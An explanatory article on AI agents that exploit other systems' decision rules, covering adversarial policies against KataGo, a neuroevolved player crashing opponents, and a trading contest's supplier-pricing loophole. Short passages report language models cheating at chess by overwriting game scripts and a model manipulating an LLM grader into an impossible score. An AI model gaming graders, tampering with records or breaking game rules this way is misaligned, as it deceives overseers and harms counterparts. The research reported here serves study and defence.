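# AI agents that exploit the decision rules of other automated systems

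## What does it mean to exploit another system's decision rule?

Exploiting a decision rule means getting an automated system to act as though some situation had arisen when it has not. Software follows simple rules about when to act. A chess program resigns once its position scores badly enough, and a web browser stops trying to load a page after several seconds without a response. An AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, regularly deals with such software as an opponent, a trading partner, a tool, a grader of its work or an online service. Any automated system in one of these roles is the agent's *counterpart*.

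A *decision rule*, or heuristic, is a fixed or learned shortcut by which a system turns limited evidence into an action. The *trigger* is the observable event that makes the rule fire, and the *intended condition* is what the designer meant the trigger to indicate. For the browser, the trigger might be thirty seconds without a reply, and the intended condition is a server that is down or out of reach. The browser cannot inspect the server, so the designer based the rule on elapsed time, which the browser can measure.

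An agent exploits the rule when it makes the trigger true while the intended condition is false, and so obtains an action that the designer meant for another situation. This definition does not depend on what goes on inside the agent. The counterpart loses the same amount whether the agent worked out from the documentation that a slow query produces an old price or learned the trick by trial and error in training, with no representation of the rule.

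Triggers can also misfire when nobody is exploiting them. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide for software engineers, describes a program that waited about 20 milliseconds for another service to respond. That limit included the time needed to set up a new secure connection, which could take longer than 20 milliseconds, so some requests timed out just after engineers put new servers into use, although nothing had failed. An exploiter deliberately causes the same mismatch between the trigger and the condition it is meant to detect, and can repeat it.

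### Four kinds of rule

A *resignation threshold* is the score below which a program concedes. A chess program on a phone, for example, may estimate its chances after each move and resign when the estimate is low enough. The rule is meant to make the program resign when its position is lost. KataGo, a Go program, used a cautious version in the matches that decided whether a new network would replace the old one. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), a player resigned only if both players had estimated its chance of winning at under 5% on each of the last five turns.

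A *timeout* is how long a system waits before doing something else, as when a browser replaces a blank page with an error message.

A *fallback default* is the action or value a system uses when information it needs is missing. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* gives the everyday example of airport staff writing flights on whiteboards when the display boards fail. Defaults are often used with timeouts, because a system has to do something once it stops waiting.

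A *trust assumption* is something a system takes as true without checking, such as who sent a message. For example, CERN's article *Computer Security* points out that the protocol that carries email allows a false sender address. Mail systems have since added checks that test whether a message came from the domain it claims, and Portland State University's *Email Security* lists these as SPF, DKIM and DMARC. A program that acts on the sender's address without such checks depends on the sender's honesty.

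### Why designers use such rules

These rules save resources or keep a system running. A program that never resigns uses all its allotted computation on every move of a hopeless game. A program that never stops waiting holds on to memory, threads and connections, and Amazon warns that a server can run out of these when many requests hang at once. Defaults keep a product working through a fault. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, attributes insecure defaults to the wish to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs low.

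Designers also measure how often these rules go wrong. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program on games against itself and let it resign to save computation. A false resignation would have taught the program that a drawn or winning position was lost. Braun therefore picked a fifth of the games at the start and did not allow them to end in resignation. These games showed how play turned out after each point where a given threshold would have triggered a resignation. A threshold qualified only if there were at least 100 such observations and they showed, with 95% confidence, that no more than 2.5% of the resignations would have thrown away a draw or a win.

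Amazon sets its timeouts in a similar way. Its engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout to the delay within which 99.9% of the other service's replies arrive.

Braun's figure is a share of resignations and Amazon's is a share of requests, but both describe honest operation. Braun's comes from games that a program played against itself, and Amazon's comes from the delays of a service under its usual traffic. If T is the trigger and C is the intended condition, Braun's test bounds P(not C | T), the probability that a position was not really lost given that its score fell below the threshold, but only over the positions that self-play produces. An opponent that looks for positions the program wrongly scores as lost will produce a different set, so the 2.5% doesn't indicate how often that opponent would succeed.

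Another weakness of fallback defaults is that they seldom run. Amazon recounts that around 2001 its shopping site began to show shipping speeds from a cache, a local store of recent answers, on each web server. If the cache failed, the server would query the main database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The direct queries locked up the database, which took down the whole site and stopped Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide. No adversary was involved. Amazon now almost always avoids fallbacks, for instance by passing the error back to the program that made the request.

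### An invented example

In this invented example, a seller's program answers price requests by looking up the current cost in a database. If the database does not reply in time, the program quotes last month's price, $80. The cost is now $100 and the normal price is $130, so a normal sale earns $30 and a sale at the old price loses $20. Timeouts that nobody causes deliberately affect 1% of requests, and each request is for one unit.

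The seller could instead refuse to quote during a timeout. Suppose that a customer who is turned away also takes a later order elsewhere, which loses the seller another $30 of margin. Under either policy, the seller fails to earn $30 on the present order. Leaving that out, the default costs 1% of $20, or $0.20 per request, and refusing costs 1% of $30, or $0.30. Including it raises the figures to $0.50 and $0.60, so the default is better by ten cents a request. This result depends on the assumption about the later order. If the seller lost only the present order, refusing would cost $0.30 per request against $0.50 for the default, and the seller should refuse.

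Now a buyer's agent finds that it can cause the timeout at will. The timeout rate was 1% under the database's usual traffic, but it is 100% for this buyer, so the buyer pays $80 every time and the seller loses $20 on every unit.

If the agent would have paid $130 if the trick had failed, each of its purchases leaves the seller $50 worse off than a policy of refusing would. Each honest request saves the seller only ten cents, so one exploiting request in about 500 cancels the whole saving.

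### Three routes to a trigger

The buyer's agent could get its $80 price in several ways.

The agent could use *permitted moves*. Suppose the site accepts requests that list thousands of items, and the agent sends one that takes the database too long to answer. The request is valid and contains nothing false. Similarly, a five-in-a-row program might win by playing legal moves that cause its opponent to stop playing. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes a real case in electricity markets. Some grids set prices with an optimisation program whose criteria are public, and an owner of power plants can time maintenance so that the program sets prices that favour the owner. According to Manheim, the American energy company Enron did this legally.

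The agent could send *false signals*, such as a forged message that appears to come from the database and reports an outage. A system that assumes the message is genuine would then use its fallback default. MITRE describes a similar chain in network switches, which use a table to send traffic only to the connection where it belongs. When the table overflows, the switch may broadcast everything. An attacker who fills the table with forged entries can then listen in, even though the network has not outgrown the table.

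Or it could *change the record* that the seller's program reads, by editing the stored price or the field that holds the database's status. The program then correctly reads a false record. MITRE's *CWE-807*, another entry in the same catalogue, gives the example of a medical records program that stores a cookie, a small file, on the user's machine after a successful login. On later visits the program checks only the cookie, so anyone who sets it to 1 by hand can see the patient's history without a password. This case is close to a false signal because the altered cookie comes from outside the program, but the program treats it as its own record of a completed login.

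Each route calls for a different defence. MITRE recommends protecting against altered records by keeping such data on the server or attaching a cryptographic code that reveals tampering. Better authentication would stop the forged outage message. Neither measure helps against the oversized request, which involves no tampering or forgery, so the seller has to limit the load or change the default. People also disagree most about whether the trick is fair when it uses only permitted moves.

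### How this differs from neighbouring ideas

*Specification gaming* is when an agent meets the letter of its own objective but misses its purpose. Manheim cites a collection of cases by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna. In one, a program that had to sort a list returned an empty one, which contains nothing out of order. The buyer's agent in the invented example need not game its own objective, since its user wanted low prices and got them, while the seller bore the loss.

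*Reward hacking* is specification gaming aimed at the *scorer*, the program or model that grades the agent's work. An automated scorer is another system with decision rules, so reward hacking it also exploits another system's decision rule. Krakovna's list includes a program that deleted the file containing the target output, which is a way of changing the record.

In an experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how particular phrases can manipulate language models. They then told it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another language model would do the scoring, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and it got a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried when it expected a human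 scorer. The 4% is an *exploit rate*, the share of runs in which an agent exploits another system's decision rule, and in this study it counts attempts. The result shows that a model can apply a trick from its training documents without being told to, but it is weak evidence about how often a model would discover one for itself.

Modelling an opponent is different from exploiting its decision rule. Predicting what others will do is part of any competent play, and Hammond and colleagues treat it as an aid to cooperation, especially when agents can communicate little. For example, an agent that knows about a seller's timeout might keep its requests short. An agent can also take advantage of an opponent's weaknesses without using a false trigger. An *adversarial policy*, a strategy trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general, may steer the game into positions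 that the opponent handles badly.

Whether a move exploits a rule depends partly on what the rule's designer had already taken into account, which makes bluffing in poker hard to classify. A bluff is a large bet on a weak hand. Against a program that always folds to large bets because it treats them as a sign of strength, a bluff fits the definition of exploitation. A better program allows for bluffs when it decides whether to fold, so a bluff against it is ordinary play.

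### Manheim's classification

Manheim's 2019 paper classifies the ways in which several optimising systems can fail together. It defines a failure as a case where an agent that can do well in some settings harms its own results because of what other agents do. Each agent optimises a metric that imperfectly represents its goal, much as a trigger imperfectly represents an intended condition. The last column of the table is an addition to Manheim's scheme.

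| Class | What happens | An example from Manheim | Matching route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents jointly push a system somewhere that at least one did not anticipate | Two pricing programs drive a biology book to tens of millions of dollars | None |
| Coordination failure | Agents clash although their goals may be compatible | Scientists spend effort on competing for grants that could go into research | None |
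| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent selects cases that the victim's model handles badly | Traders use real trades to lure others into buying or selling | Permitted moves |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | Traders post orders and quickly cancel them | False signals |
| Goal co-option | An opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on | An attacker flips labels in training data | Changing the record |

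Accidental steering and coordination failure need no exploiter, so they fall outside the subject. Manheim's simplest model of adversarial optimisation is the closest match for the seller's problem. The victim wants a quantity x to be high and the opponent wants it low. The victim sees only a reading X, which follows a normal distribution around x with variance σ²(y). The opponent sees both X and y, so it can favour cases in which y is large, where a high reading may be mostly noise, and let the victim choose by the reading. In the invented example, the timeout corresponds to the reading and the database load to y. The buyer's agent controls the load, which the seller's rule ignores.

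The other two classes, input spoofing and goal co-option, fit less well. Manheim defines input spoofing as corrupting the data from which a victim learns, but a fixed timeout does not learn from data, and a single false signal is enough to trigger it. Goal co-option suggests control over a whole system, but an exploiter may need to alter only one field.

Hammond and colleagues call Manheim's paper the work most similar to their own, but they doubt that every risk fits its account of over-optimised models. They divide failures by the agents' goals into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and list conditions that make failure more likely, such as unequal information, which lets agents gain by deceiving each other. They cite a simulated market in which an agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders, and a study of spoofing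 in which a manipulator adapted its false orders to evade successive detectors, though the disguised orders misled the market less.

Another is selection pressure, in which training and the later choices of developers and users favour some traits in agents and weed out others. When agents interact repeatedly, they exploit each other's weaknesses, which forces each to repair its own and acquire new abilities. But Hammond and colleagues tend to reserve the word "agent" for fairly autonomous, goal-directed systems, and many counterparts don't fit that description. The seller's quoting program does not adapt after a loss, so the same trick keeps working until an engineer notices.

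## How can a program win by making its opponent stop playing?

A program can win a game without playing well if its opponent crashes, passes or resigns too soon. This happened in 1997 in a graduate AI class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin. The final project was a five-in-a-row contest on an infinite board, and most students entered programs that searched through possible moves. One entry instead used neuroevolution, in which an algorithm randomly changes a population of neural networks and breeds from those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that this player won many games by requesting a move extremely far away, after which its opponents ran out of memory and forfeited.

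### How the distant move worked

1. The network took the board as its input and gave the coordinates of its next move as its output. The output units used an exponential function, which allowed very large coordinates.
2. The network opened the game with a move at an enormous distance.
3. The opposing program enlarged its stored copy of the board until the copy included that square.
4. The copy outgrew the computer's memory, the program crashed, and it forfeited the match.

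Lehman and colleagues give no coordinates, but a single distant move can quickly exhaust memory. For example, if a program stores every square between (0, 0) and (1,000,000, 1,000,000), it needs about a trillion cells to record one stone at the far corner, or about a terabyte at one byte per cell. A unit with an exponential output can easily produce such coordinates, since raising its input from 5 to 14 raises its output from about 148 (e⁵) to about 1.2 million (e¹⁴).

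The win depended on two decision rules. The opponents enlarged their stored boards whenever a move fell outside them, which works well when play spreads outward a few squares at a time. The contest counted a crashed program as the loser, which is reasonable when the program's own faults cause the crash. A very distant move made the opponent's board too large for its memory, and the resulting crash counted as a loss even though neither player had five in a row. A program that stored only a list of occupied squares would have needed a few bytes to record the same move. Lehman and colleagues call the distant moves "non-existent", but every pair of coordinates is a square on an infinite board, so the trick seems to have used only permitted moves.

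Evolution could find this trick by chance. If the algorithm selects networks by how often they win, a win by forfeit counts as much as a win by five in a row. Playing well against a search program takes many well-adjusted connections, whereas a distant opening move takes only one very large output. Once a random change produced that output, the network won more often and left more offspring. Lehman and colleagues note more generally that evolution can often exploit a loophole in a measure more simply than it can achieve what the experimenter wanted. The same process can produce programs that crash or stall the software that grades them.

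The story is one of 32 anecdotes in the paper, all chosen from researchers' submissions. The paper doesn't report a win rate or list the opponents that crashed. The anecdote shows that the exploit happened, but not how common such exploits are.

### Why two passes end a game of Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) measured a similar exploit much more carefully in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. One program won by getting KataGo to pass too early.

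In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and normally does so when no further move would help. Two passes in a row end the game, because they usually mean that the board is settled and neither player has anything left to gain.

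People then agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. Programs usually cannot discuss this. The Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go avoid the discussion by counting the board as it stands. Each player scores for their own stones and for empty areas that touch only their own stones. If one black stone sits in a large white area, the empty points around it count for nobody, even if White could easily capture the stone. White therefore has to capture such stones before passing.

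Wang and colleagues softened this slightly. Their version automatically removed enemy stones from inside any group that was already completely safe, and it gave White 6.5 extra points for moving second. It did not remove enemy stones from areas that were only very likely to be safe.

### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning. KataGo normally improves on both by searching through possible continuations. A *visit* is one step of that search, so the number of visits per move measures how far KataGo looks ahead. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that with more than 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

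KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacking program, or adversary, learned by playing against a copy of KataGo whose network never changed, so a weakness the adversary found in one game was still there in the next. The adversary trained only on its own turns. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

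The adversary also used tree search, which adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. When it is the searcher's turn at a position x, the search follows the move to the next position c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions explored from c onwards, π(c) is the probability that the policy gives to the move, and S counts the positions explored so far. The constant α sets how much the search favours unexplored moves. The second term shrinks as the search spends more time on c, so the formula balances moves that look good against moves that it has hardly tried. (For the adversary, V and S leave out most positions where KataGo is to move.)

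Ordinary search uses the searcher's own network at the opponent's turns too, and assumes that the opponent will choose what is worst for the searcher. This makes sense when a program plays itself, but it misses the opponent's mistakes. The adversary's search instead drew each reply from KataGo's own policy. If KataGo was likely to pass in a position, the tree contained that pass, and the adversary could steer the game towards it. Another version ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, which multiplied the amount of computation by KataGo's search budget.

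The adversary's network started from random weights and would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an older version of KataGo and moved to a newer one each time the adversary was winning more than half its games.

### The attack that made KataGo pass

The resulting *pass-adversary* won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest KataGo network playing without search. Training it took 20.4 days on one V100 data-centre chip and used 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

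The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, most of which KataGo controls. KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary scores for its corner, while KataGo scores nothing for the empty points around the scattered stones.

In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its final move, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of about 135 points. KataGo was actually one move away from losing by about 86 points, though passing would have been sensible with the lead it predicted. The adversary's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so the positions were not too hard for a neural network to evaluate.

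KataGo had already won these games by human conventions, but Wang and colleagues point out that it lost under rules it had trained on, and that they had switched off the options that make it play in a more human way. KataGo trained on a mixture of rule sets, with the current one supplied to the network as an input, and the rules in these games were at least as common in training as any others. This rules out a configuration mistake, although the network's tendency to pass could still have come from training on the other rule sets. The researchers conjecture that KataGo lost because the adversary's games looked very different from those it had played against itself.

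Much cruder strategies also worked sometimes. A program that played random legal moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, usually because of White's extra points. An older KataGo network lost every game to this strategy.

A small amount of search by KataGo largely stopped the pass-adversary, whose win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move. When the adversary used the more compute-intensive search that modelled KataGo's search, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and by 32 visits it could no longer exploit KataGo. This is probably because KataGo's search can follow its own pass with a pass by the opponent, which ends the game and gives the search the true score instead of the network's estimate.

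### How to tell an exploit from better play

To rule out that the pass-adversary beat KataGo simply by being better at Go, Wang and colleagues looked for *non-transitivity*, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This could not happen consistently if playing strength were a single scale. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the pass-adversary overwhelmingly, although KataGo, which loses to the pass-adversary, would easily beat any novice.

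The human games were an imperfect comparison, because the adversary's search still modelled its opponent as KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model would have changed much, since their adversaries often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

Non-transitivity shows that a winning strategy is narrow, but not that it uses a false trigger. Rock, paper and scissors form the same kind of cycle without any deception. The test can also miss an exploit, because a program that holds one in reserve and plays better than everyone else loses to no one, so it forms no cycle. In KataGo's case, the stronger evidence for a false trigger is that KataGo passed in almost every game while wrongly rating its position as won.

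### Forbidding the early pass

Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that let KataGo pass only when it had no legal moves left outside completely safe territory. A group counts as safe if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. The rule barely affected ordinary play; without search, the modified KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the original. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the modified version, which confirms that it had been winning by getting KataGo to pass early.

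The new rule created another weakness. In a position called a *seki*, two opposing groups share their last empty points, and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The original KataGo passed in one such position and won by 8.5 points. The modified KataGo was not allowed to pass, so it had to play, lost its stones and fell behind by 25.5 points. The researchers discovered this when another adversary learned to set up such positions. That adversary lost to the original KataGo, which could pass.

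They also repeated the main attack against the modified KataGo, training a new adversary from random weights. This produced a different strategy, the *cyclic attack*. The adversary sets up a small group and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, often until the move before.

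Training the cyclic attack took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and over a hundred times as much as training the pass-adversary. But search protected KataGo much less against the cyclic attack than against the pass-adversary. The table gives the cyclic attack's results against the original KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Cyclic attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
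| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had missed its last chance to win, and it still chose a losing move every time.

The attack won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits against the version that could not pass early. But when the researchers ran it for a month on a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Without further training it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, with resignation turned off in both.

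People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot then available on the server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that would almost guarantee a human professional the win.

The cyclic attack is an adversarial policy that wins by steering KataGo into positions it misjudges and capturing its stones, rather than by making it stop playing. In the expert's games, KataGo resigned only once its ring was beyond saving, so a real loss triggered its resignation threshold. The rule against early passing fixed one decision rule but not the underlying misjudgement, so the next attack exploited that misjudgement directly.

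### Later attempts to make Go programs robust

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, this training had largely defeated the original attack, which won none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits. But after more training against the improved network, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

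*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was much longer training on attack positions, which the December 2023 and May 2024 versions of KataGo had already received. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat a KataGo network and the network then learned to beat the adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings.

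They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's training computation as a share of the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
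| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The transformer's figure is so high because the transformer trained for a fairly short time, while the attacker's total includes all the work that went into the original cyclic attack. In the *gift attack*, which was new, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones when KataGo could take back one at most, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then forbids even that recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

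All three defences made attacking harder, but new attacks still beat them. Defending against one particular attack was easy. After nine rounds, the defended network won most games against every earlier adversary when it used some search, but small changes to the ring's shape were enough to beat it again. An amateur who understands the attack can handle all these variations by capturing the group inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks had not learned the general idea of a ring. Because the transformer had the same weakness, they suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

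They also mention a concurrent project that combined a convolutional network with a transformer. The hybrid did better on a set of cyclic positions but remained vulnerable. Their suggestions include finding attacks with less computation, because in the nine-round experiment the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. They also suggest updating a program while someone is attacking it, which would remove the frozen opponent that the attack method depends on.

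### Cheating at chess

The Go attacks used only permitted moves, but an agent with access to the computer that runs a game can also break the rules. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. Many cheated, either by using Stockfish to choose their own moves or by overwriting the game's scripts. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents never cheated in chess and Go games while others cheated in every run, and that rewording one sentence of a chess prompt could sharply reduce cheating.

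### Evolving against one opponent or many

The five-in-a-row player and the Go adversaries became good at beating particular opponents. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether facing more varied opponents produces more general strength. It used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which two or more small programs run in the same simulated memory. Each program tries to be the last one running, for example by writing an instruction into memory that stops any program that executes it. Crashing the opponent is the game's stated aim, so winning that way is ordinary play.

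A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the programs and then repeatedly modified them, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the best of several types. The score rewarded programs for surviving and for eliminating others. In a battle between two programs, 2 points are spread evenly over the length of the battle, and the programs still running at each moment split the points for that moment. If one program crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the other gets 1.5.

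In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program won or tied. But the average evolved program won or tied against only 27.9% of the human programs. Most of the evolved programs were specialists, much like the Go adversaries.

In the second experiment, each round evolved a new program to beat the winners of earlier rounds, so the set of opponents kept growing. The researchers started 96 separate runs from different human programs and tested the winners against 317 human programs. On average, winners from later rounds beat or tied a larger share of the human programs, and one of the best evolved programs beat or tied about 85% of them. Winners from separate runs also became more alike in their results, though not in their code.

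The researchers also counted cycles in which program A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The number of these cycles fell by 77% when each new program had to compete against as many as ten earlier winners instead of only the latest one. A program that faces only the latest winner can succeed with a trick that would fail against an older one. Such a trick helps much less when the program must face older winners too.

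So training against one opponent mostly produced narrow exploits, while training against a growing set produced more general strength. The Go network that went through nine rounds had also trained against a growing history of attacks and still lost to a new one, but it faced a much harder test. Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents specifically to beat the finished network, whereas Kumar and colleagues tested their programs against opponents that people had written without knowing about those programs. The evolved Core War programs might well lose to opponents trained this way too, since the first experiment found a specialist that could beat or tie almost every fixed program it was given.

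## How do trading and negotiating programs profit from a counterpart's fixed rules?

Trading programs often deal with counterparts whose pricing rules are fixed and sometimes public. In 2003 the designers of a trading contest published the formula its simulated suppliers would use. Within about a month, most of the leading entrants were exploiting the same weakness in it. One team then found a second weakness that let it block the others.

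### Half price on the first day

In the supply-chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, an annual research tournament, six programs ran rival computer makers for 220 simulated days, with 15 seconds of real time for each day's decisions. They bought processors, motherboards, memory and hard disks from eight suppliers, assembled PCs and bid for customers' orders. The program with the highest profit won, and unsold stock did not count. *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, describes the contest from the perspective of the University of Michigan team, whose program was Deep Maize.

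To buy parts, a program sent a supplier a request that named a quantity and a delivery date. The supplier replied with an offer, which the program could accept or decline. The supplier calculated its price per unit as

p = b − 0.5b × (free capacity) / (500 × days ahead).

A supplier's price is b − 0.5b × (free capacity ÷ normal output), where b is the part's base price. Normal output is 500 units per day multiplied by the number of days until delivery. Free capacity is what the supplier expects to produce by the delivery date, minus what it has already committed to other orders. For delivery in 30 days, normal output is 15,000 units. If 9,000 of those units are already committed, 6,000 are free and the price is b − 0.5b × 0.4, or 0.8b. A fully booked supplier charges b.

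On day 0 no supplier has any commitments, so free capacity equals 500 × days ahead, the fraction is 1, and the price is 0.5b for any delivery date. The formula also doesn't include the size of the request, so the price per unit is the same for 10,000 units as for ten.

A discount for spare capacity makes sense when business is slow, but on day 0 the capacity is unused only because the game has just begun. The most that customers would pay for a PC ranged from 75% to 125% of the combined base price of its parts, so a program that bought parts at half price would normally make money unless the market filled up with PCs.

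### The rush to buy

TacTex, the University of Texas entry, requested 8,000 of each part from each supplier on the first day of its first qualifying game. More programs copied the approach during July, and by the second practice round every program ranked above Deep Maize was buying heavily on the first day. Estelle and colleagues noticed that nobody mentioned the tactic on the contest's message boards, possibly because the teams knew how much it mattered.

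Each large order made the next one more attractive because it used up suppliers' capacity, which raised later prices and left less for programs that waited. But the programs had to place these orders before they knew how many PCs customers would want. If demand was low, they all held parts they had already paid for, and they cut PC prices to get rid of them. Suppliers also considered requests in random order, so which program got which parts depended on luck.

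To reduce its risk, TacTex requested the largest quantities it could possibly need, in batches of 8,800, 4,400, 2,200, 1,100 and 550 units (Pardoe and Stone, 2004, *TacTex-03*). The first customer requests arrived the next day, before TacTex had to answer the suppliers' offers, so it estimated demand first and accepted only the batches it expected to use. It lost little by declining the rest, and Deep Maize soon exploited the same freedom much more aggressively.

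Buying on day 0 got the lowest price. *Value-Driven Procurement in the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues) reports that WhiteBear, a finalist that bought only on day 0, paid exactly half the base price on average. But it finished last of the six finalists and bought about 54,000 parts per game, compared with the winner's 254,000. *Design and Analysis of the MinneTAC-03 Supply-Chain Trading Agent* (Ketter, Kryzhnyaya and colleagues, 2004) reports that in games with high demand, the offers a program received on the first day correlated strongly with its results.

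### Deep Maize's request for 85,000 units

The Michigan team had designed Deep Maize to forecast demand and buy parts steadily, which was little use if the other programs bought a year's supply on day 0. So the team decided to block the other programs' requests that day.

1. On day 0, Deep Maize asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each part it made, for delivery by day 30. That is 170 days of normal output, so no supplier could deliver it on time.
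2. The supplier made two offers instead: a partial delivery of up to 14,000 units on day 30, or the full quantity around day 172.
3. The supplier reserved capacity for these offers before it knew whether Deep Maize would accept them.
4. Any request that the supplier considered later that day therefore got an offer with a delivery date too late to be useful.
5. Deep Maize accepted the partial delivery at the low price and declined the rest, which released the remaining capacity.

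Under the reservation rule, the supplier sets goods aside when a buyer requests them, because the buyer may want them. Deep Maize requested 85,000 units when it wanted at most 14,000. This was permitted, since a request did not commit anyone to buy. Rivals still got their parts if the supplier happened to consider their requests first.

The designers had foreseen this kind of blocking. Under their rules, a program that declined offers would have its later requests considered after those of other programs. This penalty was a weak deterrent because most rivals did nearly all their important buying on day 0, which left little competition for capacity afterwards.

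Deep Maize did not use the tactic in the first semifinal, where it came fourth in its group and qualified. It introduced the tactic the next morning. Halfway through the first game, someone in the contest's chatroom asked "why we can't get hard disks?"

### Why the whole field earned more

The table shows how many parts the programs ordered from their day-0 requests, averaged over each pairing of a supplier and a part. A supplier could normally make 110,000 units of a part in a whole game.

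| Round | Deep Maize | Units ordered from day-0 requests | Average profit per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal 1, group 1 | Absent | 59,390 | $2.97 million |
| Semifinal 1, group 2 | Played without blocking | 46,989 | −$3.05 million |
| Semifinal 2, group 1 | Blocked | 27,377 | $7.02 million |
| Semifinal 2, group 2 | Absent | 70,744 | −$17.51 million |
| Final | Blocked | 27,172 | $4.05 million |

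(Network problems prevented the blocking in one game of the second semifinal and two games of the final.)

RedAgent, from McGill University, won the final with an average profit of $11.61 million, and Deep Maize came second with $9.47 million. Both programs bought many more parts on the two days after day 0, and RedAgent adapted well when its first orders failed. Others coped badly. In the semifinal group where Deep Maize used its blocking strategy, RedAgent earned $25.09 million on average while TAC-o-matic lost $13.50 million.

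These groups had different programs and different levels of customer demand. Across all semifinal and final games, programs averaged a profit of $3.97 million with blocking and a loss of $4.02 million without it, but the difference was only marginally significant. After adjusting for demand, Estelle and colleagues estimated an average profit of $5.20 million with blocking and an average loss of $1.41 million without it.

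A later, cleaner test used copies of Deep Maize that differed only in how they bought on day 0. One version bought aggressively and the other treated day 0 like any other day. Without a blocker, each additional aggressive program reduced the combined profits of all six programs by $20.9 million. With a blocker present, the number of aggressive programs made no significant difference.

Each aggressive program did better by buying early, though all would have done better if none had. The researchers looked for equilibria, in which no program can gain by changing only its own strategy. Without a blocker, in the equilibrium where all six programs use the same strategy, each buys aggressively with probability 0.82 and loses $9.59 million on average. With a blocker, there are two such equilibria, with average profits of $5.92 million and $7.01 million. The blocker stopped programs from committing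 to huge supplies before they knew demand. In the tournament, this helped most when demand was low, and it seems to have reduced profits in the games with the highest demand, when large early orders would have been profitable.

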